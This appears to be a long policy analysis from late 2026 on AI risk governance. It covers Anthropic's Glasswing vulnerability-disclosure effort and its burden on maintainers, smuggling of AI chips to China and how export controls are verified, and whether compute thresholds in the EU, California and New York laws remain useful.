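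The shortage of people to confirm each flaw, write a report, and design and release a patch had become a bigger problem than finding the flaws. By November outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and judged 6,009 to be real, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 to maintainers after this review. It sent maintainers another 3,225 unreviewed, often because they had asked for everything. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, yet some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The software industry also usually allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, which uses up most of a four-month buffer.

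### What outsiders make of the results

The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its count but listed only 15 more as fixed. Garrity could trace 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. He concludes that the evidence does not support the claims about the model's danger.

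Few of the flaws were exploited, but this is weak evidence for that conclusion. We would expect the same result whether the flaws were trivial or defenders had fixed them first, which was the purpose of the project.

*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, checked Garrity's figures against Anthropic's and found them accurate but partly misread. Garrity counted the 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed, while Anthropic counts all 629 for which maintainers have released a fix. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and says that KIberblick itself runs a small scanning service. It agrees with Garrity that the burden falls on the maintainers.

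The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports them both. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early November he had assessed 34 of them and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. That accuracy is much lower than the 94% in Anthropic's figures, which cover only findings that outside firms reviewed. Maintainers who have to dismiss reports like these have less time to fix real flaws.

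Checking AI bug reports more thoroughly before sending them to maintainers would help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. KIberblick says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws its own service has reported, though that is a small and self-selected sample.

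A patch does not protect anyone until it reaches their computer. Until then, an attacker can study it to learn what it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases before users got the update, at about $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore have less of a head start than the number of patches suggests, and speeding up updates can matter as much as finding more flaws.

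Glasswing seems to have worked best where the people who found a flaw could also fix it. Mozilla repaired its browser within weeks, and businesses using a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteer-run projects made their repairs after most of the buffer had passed. It is hard to say whether they would have done worse without Glasswing, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with Mythos in April.

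### Defenders without access

A restriction that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from most defenders. Anthropic has widened the project, but it also says "millions of organizations and developers" are vulnerable to cyberattacks. A small software company outside the project could not examine its code with Mythos, and now faces attackers who have GLM-5.3. Even the chosen defenders depend on the developer and its government. In June 2026, an export directive interrupted their access to Mythos 5.

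Excluded companies lose less than it first appears. Until somebody else had a comparable model, attackers lacked one too, so an excluded company was in roughly the same position as before April. Many also benefit indirectly. A hospital gains nothing from running Mythos on software it did not write, but it does gain when it installs the manufacturer's fix. The companies with the most to complain about are those that write important code themselves and were left off the list. Even they could use public models, which find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

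Open release would give defenders and attackers the tool at the same time. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, thinks defenders would gain, because a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If he is right that attackers adapt faster, a head start for defenders is worth more than equal access, at least where the defenders are slow institutions.

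### Wasted time

The time a control gains may go unused, because the danger is invisible while the control holds and a hospital or water company has other things to spend money on. Anyone who defends a control because it gains time should therefore be able to say who will do what with that time, and who will pay.

Toner acknowledges that her strategy may fail even if people try. Someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Improving the security of critical infrastructure may be extremely difficult. Several dangers may also overlap. If defences take 12 months to build and a new dangerous capability appears every four months, defenders are always working on three sets of defences at once, and attackers always have a capability that defenders are not ready for.

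*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in autumn 2026 that people had begun to call "Black October", and cites reports that cybersecurity responders were overstretched. Lambert sees this as a fairly hopeful sign that more people and money are going into repairs, but he expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

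### Spending on resilience instead

Some critics would rather put the effort into resilience, the capacity to adapt to whatever happens. In the formula T + s − D, cutting a month from T, the time defences need, is worth as much as adding a month to D, the delay. Reducing T from 12 months to seven therefore does as much good as a five-month delay, without withholding the model from anyone.

Resilience also protects for longer than a delay does. A delay protects against one capability until a competitor catches up, and the next capability needs another delay. An organisation that learns to install updates in a day instead of a month is safer against every later model and against human hackers. Resilience does not depend on restraint by a laboratory in another country. Bernardi and colleagues add that resilience makes open development less dangerous, so society can keep more of the benefits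 of openness.

Resilience takes time to build, and a delay provides some of that time. If everyone gets a capability on the first day, even a well-prepared society is exposed until it finishes its remaining defences. In cybersecurity, frontier models can also do some of the defensive work, and that work is easier to finish if attackers do not have the models yet. Toner and Bernardi et al. both treat access controls and adaptation as complements.

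The value of a delay depends partly on how long defenders need to prepare. If an organisation can patch its software in three months, a delay of four to seven months can cover all the work, and a longer delay adds nothing. If preparing for engineered pandemics takes ten years, a six-month delay shortens the exposure from 120 months to 114. That may still be worth having if one outbreak could kill millions, but most of the protection has to come from doing that work faster. Holding back a model would be a poor substitute for vaccines and disease monitoring if it took money or attention away from them.

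Toner does not apply this argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, and she regards the adaptation buffer as a variation on that. She is much less confident that people could adapt in time to machines more capable than humans, which nobody has experience with.

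## Have chip export controls achieved anything despite smuggling?

How much the controls have achieved depends on how much more compute Chinese companies would have had without them. Smuggling narrows that gap, as do legal alternatives such as Chinese chips and American chips rented abroad.

### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to China of AI chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions that could calculate about as fast as the originals but had slower connections between chips. A year later the department restricted those too, and extended the rules to any company headquartered in China, wherever it was buying. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip that met the new limits. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time the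 department restricted that chip as well, in April 2025.

The department lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. After a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping that year, Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 policy of reviewing licences case by case followed. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

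Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia for a few days in November while Huang was out of office, put these licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping but did not say why.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chips (the Blackwell generation) | No sales to China |
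| H20 | The US lifted its restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports |
| H200 | The US considers licences case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Commerce issued guidance in May 2026 |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Commerce issued a rule in November 2026 |
| Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act and MATCH Act | Congressional leaders have agreed to add them to the annual defence bill, which has not passed yet |

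*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Since the government already refuses to allow Blackwell sales, the main effect would be to stop a president from changing his mind, as Trump did over the H200. The Chip Security Act covers tracking chips abroad, and the MATCH Act covers the machines that make them. The three bills have a good chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's bill.

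### Estimating what smugglers moved

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, based on how many left the legal supply chain outside China and how many were sold to final users inside China. The two estimates should roughly match because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and two of them made up nearly nine-tenths of that total. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a company that could not have stored or used so many. Brokers then allegedly sent most of them to China. But prosecutors have specified only $510 million worth that arrived there, so Epoch AI assumed that the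 servers that reached China were worth between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that changed owners just after the 2023 rules. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none, some or all of the missing 50,000 reached China.

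To account for smuggling nobody had noticed, Epoch AI guessed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, though it treated anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. It based this figure largely on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it thought were better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender often exposes his earlier deals. After discounting for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, it reached a median estimate of about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

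The second estimate multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sold. Reporters had counted between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for companies that smuggled chips for their own use. The median estimate was 700,000 H100 equivalents.

Combining the two methods gave the published median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks because the top of each method's range is about ten times the bottom, and a few of the same cases appear in both.

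Other estimates are similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

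CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers warn that this information is patchy and probably unreliable. Most of the Chinese sellers that reporters interviewed used foreign shell companies and simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

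C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade through public records, found far smaller numbers. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million in about six months, usually through obscure companies and as part of much larger contracts. Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments worth $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 540 chips, a tiny fraction of the Epoch AI and CNAS estimates. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, so its findings are better evidence of routes and buyers than of the total. Most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, so the controls are failing to stop some of the buyers the US government worries about most.

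### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025. On that estimate, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips, of which 1.3 million came from legal imports and domestic production. The world had about 22 million. The amount smuggled is uncertain, and with the 1.3 million and 22 million held fixed, a different estimate would change both China's total and its share of the world's compute.

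| Smuggled through 2025 (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Increase due to smuggling | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 million | none | 6% |
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 22% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 50% | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 121% | 13% |

On the central estimate, smuggling increased China's stock of compute by half, but China still had less than a tenth of the world's total. CNAS is right that smuggling on this scale significantly undermines the controls, but China's share is small even on the highest estimate. The figures don't include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

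### What China would have had without controls

China's share of compute might have been small even without the controls, so its size doesn't show that they worked. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much compute China would have had if sales had been unrestricted, but its figures allow a rough calculation.

One effect of the controls is a higher price for smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks could be one and a half to two times the ordinary price. In one case, a smuggler sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a mark-up of 28%. A buyer with a fixed budget who pays double gets half as many chips. A ban on certain buyers should raise prices in this way when sellers run some risk of punishment. By Cook and Leitzel's argument about guns, a mark-up near zero would have meant that the ban was close to futile.

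Buying chips legally was also expensive. Chinese companies spent $18 billion on H20s and got only about 220,000 H100e, at $82,000 each. One smuggling case in Epoch AI's list involved 5,600 H100s that would ordinarily have cost $140 million, or $25,000 each. Even at double that price, a smuggled H100 was much cheaper than H20s with the same computing power. That explains much of the smuggling, though this comparison understates the H20's value for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory.

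If Chinese companies had spent the same money at ordinary prices, with no restrictions, the $18 billion would have bought about 720,000 H100e instead of 220,000. The money spent on smuggled chips would have bought 1 million to 1.3 million instead of 660,000. With the 1.1 million H100e that China got in other ways, the total would have been 2.8 to 3.1 million, or 13% to 14% of the world's compute. By this estimate, the controls cut China's compute by about a third, even with the smuggling. Smugglers recovered around two-fifths of the compute that the controls would have withheld if nobody had broken them.

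That probably underestimates the effect, since companies would presumably have spent more if they could have bought better chips legally. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and the other countries affected by the rules had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. The same share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would be 4.4 to 5.5 million H100e, more than twice what China had. This may overstate what China would have had without the controls, because American companies' spending on AI grew enormously after 2023 and Chinese companies might not have kept up.

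Rental prices give some reason to doubt that the controls caused a severe chip shortage in China in their first two years. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, whereas a severe shortage should have made them more expensive there. The report came before the H20 ban and before smugglers were selling Blackwells in large numbers.

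### Similar models with less compute

Chinese models have not fallen far behind despite the smaller stock of chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when its weights came out in November 2026. People who think the controls are futile can reasonably question how much a shortage of compute matters if the best Chinese laboratories can get that close.

Chinese AI companies have stayed competitive partly by learning to use less computing power. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which competed with leading American ones, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had made with slower connections to comply with the 2022 export rules. DeepSeek's engineers designed their software to compensate for the slow connections. Distillation from stronger models also helped.

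More efficient methods do not remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips. American companies could apply DeepSeek's published methods to many times as many chips. Compute also limits how many people can use a model and how many copies of it can work at once, which test scores don't measure. Without the controls, the gap between American and Chinese models might have been even smaller, or Chinese models might be ahead. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up for a lack of compute when training frontier models in the short term. If they were right, a lack of compute was still holding those companies back.

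### Renting instead of buying

Until the November 2026 rule, China may have gained access to many more chips by renting them abroad than by smuggling them. Megaspeed's business, for example, was to supply computing power to Chinese customers. Even if all 50,000 of its missing chips went to China, 86,000 remained in its data centres.

The new rule covers overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that operators must identify the people who use their chips, and that exporters will need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal. She says the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese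 firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days. Either way, it is too early to know how much the rule has reduced chip renting. The AI Overwatch Act and a separate bill that has passed the House would also restrict renting.

The United States loses less control when Chinese companies rent chips abroad than when chips are smuggled into China. Washington cannot control a chip in a Chinese warehouse, but a government can order a data centre in Malaysia to close an account, or refuse to let its owner buy more chips. Two CNAS researchers, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, have therefore argued that America should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them. Renting keeps that control only if data centre operators know who their customers are and are honest about it, and the case of Megaspeed gives reason to doubt that they will be. The company denies wrongdoing, but NPR reports that Huang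 told senators Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data centres.

### Chinese chips

China's remaining alternative is to make its own chips, mainly through Huawei, but so far the quantities are modest. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built without foreign partners by 2025 and whose hardware was publicly known. It found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

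Epoch AI's figures also imply that Chinese manufacturers had produced less than 5% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. About 1.1 million H100e of China's compute was neither smuggled nor in H20s, and that includes the Nvidia chips China bought legally before October 2023. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in giving a low number, and some analysts expected more. But Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e in 2025, so even double Kessler's figure would have been less than the smuggled supply.

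According to CNAS, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured some of Huawei's chips and came under investigation for it. Part of the apparent switch to Chinese chips was therefore another leak in the export controls.

The smuggling is evidence that the substitutes for Nvidia chips are inadequate. Buyers would not pay as much as twice the normal price for an Nvidia chip with uncertain support if Huawei could supply enough equally good chips. CNAS attributes the demand to Nvidia's better performance, larger supply and more mature software.

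Chinese chip production will grow, and how fast depends partly on separate controls on chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act would tighten these by restricting sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allied governments to align their rules. Negotiators have already softened the bill by replacing a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Dutch have a strong reason to resist. But only a few companies could supply these machines, compared with the hundreds that sold encryption in the 1990s.

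### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build a rival to Nvidia. A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips buys from Huawei instead, and its engineers write software for Huawei's chips and find their faults. Once that software is good, Huawei can sell to the rest of the world as well. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. He has an obvious financial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible.

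The reply is that China was going to develop its own chips anyway. The Chinese government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. Huawei launched an AI chip in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips, although the United States had already started restricting Huawei itself.

The best test so far of whether selling American chips to China slows its effort to replace them came when Washington relaxed the rules. The Chinese government restricted H20 imports after the US lifted its ban, and Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 policy doesn't appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. This is strong evidence against selling chips now as a way to keep China dependent.

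Beijing's refusal of the H20 is weaker evidence about the original decision to impose controls. Beijing may have refused the chip because the previous three years had taught it that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. In that case the controls did speed up China's self-sufficiency, and reopening sales cannot make Beijing forget that risk. Both sides are probably partly right. The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but Chinese AI companies were content with Nvidia, and the controls gave them a reason to buy from Huawei.

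How much this matters depends on when AI becomes decisive for military power. If that happens within a few years, a large reduction in China's compute now is worth a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. If it takes decades, Huang's worry is much more serious, because Huawei will still be a rival after the reduction has ended. The compute figures can't show which will happen, but they do show that Chinese chips had not made up for the missing American ones by the end of 2025.

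### Huang before the Senate

Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang admitted the smuggling to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, but insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export controls and was improving its safeguards. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and said that Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through it.

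He also said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, which had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on a list of customers it would not sell to. By then, Nvidia had known about the investigation for months.

Huang has argued against the controls, but his admission in testimony is better evidence for enforcing them than for dropping them. Smuggling shows that the rules can be evaded. It also shows that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips badly enough to break American law and pay extra. If Huawei's chips had already replaced Nvidia's, as the claim that the controls have failed suggests, there would be much less smuggling. Huang seems to have moved toward enforcement himself. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, "and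 now you're saying you're for it?"

### Checking where the chips are

The most promising way to strengthen the controls is to verify where chips are. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five approaches: inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and electronic location methods. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and an electronic method that times signals between the chip and trusted servers met all four criteria.

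The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, varying their assumptions about costs and smuggling. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. The researchers still recommend visits as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious signal. Visits alone can fail. Nvidia's own staff inspected one order for 2,400 H100s because it was so large, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

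The industry has disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not comment on his account, which Newsroom America relays in *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

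The Chip Security Act might not require the methods that the researchers found reliable, because it would let the Commerce Department choose among several, including inspections, timed signals and companies' own statements. A company set up to divert chips would presumably make a false statement, and the researchers judged that inventory software was not secure enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found another weakness in the text that a House committee passed in March. The bill refers to "periodic" inspections, which a company might be able to predict, moving chips back into place before the inspectors arrived. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at short notice. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post a quick reading, but the point about notice seems right.

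The March text also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips shipped or moved after that, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands already in China. Feldgoise adds that timed signals have serious limitations.

Export controls also need people to follow up leads. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions. The limited resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the rules, suggest that technical controls would have to handle much of the enforcement. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million. CNAS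 supported a White House request to raise the bureau's whole budget from $191 million to $313 million. It thought fines would probably recover the money, since each of several smuggling cases from 2024 could have brought a penalty of more than $200 million.

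## Is a compute threshold useful if capable models can be trained below it?

A compute threshold places legal duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Unlike chip controls, which try to keep computing power away from certain buyers, it doesn't limit how much developers can use. Critics argue that a threshold is futile because developers can increasingly make dangerous models with less compute than it specifies.

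### What the laws require above the line

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold carries "systemic risk", meaning dangers that could spread through society, for example to public health or security. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

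California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. The California law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every developer above the threshold to publish a short report on each new model and to tell the state about serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

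New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act in March 2026 that is very similar to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The New York details below come from the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January.

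| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

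None of these laws prohibits training a model. New York comes closest to requiring a permit. A large developer must file a statement listing its addresses, owners and contact people before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and a company that doesn't file pays $1,000 a day. In both states, the fines for missing reports apply only to developers above the revenue line, so a small company that trains a very large model has duties but faces no such fine for ignoring them.

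Congress may override the state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### How a capable model ends up below the line

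Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after and 3.7 × 10^24 the year after that, which is below even the European threshold. In general, if the requirement starts at C and falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches a threshold T after

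ln(C/T) / ln(r)

years. With a threefold fall, a tenfold drop takes 2.1 years.

It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the compute needed fell 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold drop takes about three and a half years. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Some algorithms help only in large runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, so the small experiments may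 understate the gains at the frontier.

As training algorithms become more efficient, models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more capable. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is as good as one that would originally have needed 9 × 10^26. Computation also gets cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold.

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behavior that scored well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

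California and New York count this later training towards the total, but it often hasn't added much compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cited industry estimates that it took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, and expected the share to grow. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and the later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well short of the American threshold, even if the later stages turned an ordinary model into the best in the world.

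The computation a model uses to produce its answers doesn't count toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and they think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by starting from somebody else's model. California's definition covers only a developer that has itself used, or means to use, the threshold amount of compute, so a start-up that downloads a frontier model and retrains it with little compute seems to fall outside it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the new model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. An early version of New York's RAISE Act counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier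 model, but the amended bill has no such clause.

Few of these misses involve anyone trying to evade the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that companies might keep a model just under the threshold. But to do that deliberately, a company would have to use less compute than it wants, just to avoid reports that, as California's legislature noted, the major developers already publish in some form. Companies would have a much stronger incentive to stay under the threshold if crossing it meant waiting for a licence.

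### The pace in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an unusually detailed record of its progress by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). It reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of an unseen text before any later training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives GPT-4's loss as 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40%. A loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, corresponds to 47%.

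Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until early 2026, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, a model at 0.76 would reach that range in roughly five or six months.

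It isn't clear what this means for thresholds, because OpenAI plotted the loss against the date, not against training compute. If better algorithms and data explain the fall in loss, the compute needed for a given ability is probably dropping faster than before, and thresholds are going out of date faster. But OpenAI may mainly have trained bigger models, which a threshold would still cover. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw partly favors this explanation, suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. The public reports that California and New York require wouldn't provide the data for this, because developers don't have to disclose training compute in them.

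Capability can also improve for years without much change in pre-training. Pre-training seems to have changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. This evidence calls for some caution because OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the resulting curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

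### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in a 2024 essay. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Small recent models beat much larger old ones. For example, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict loss fairly well but do not predict which abilities a model will have. She concluded that the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk.

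OpenAI's record supports her second point. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in 2024. They agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argued that every alternative was worse for deciding which developers to look at first. Compute correlates with capability, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it to some extent. For example, DeepSeek published that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

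Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to be an initial filter that triggers notification and testing. The tests would determine what precautions a model needs. Hooker's objections are much stronger against a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe than against one that uses the threshold to choose which models to examine.

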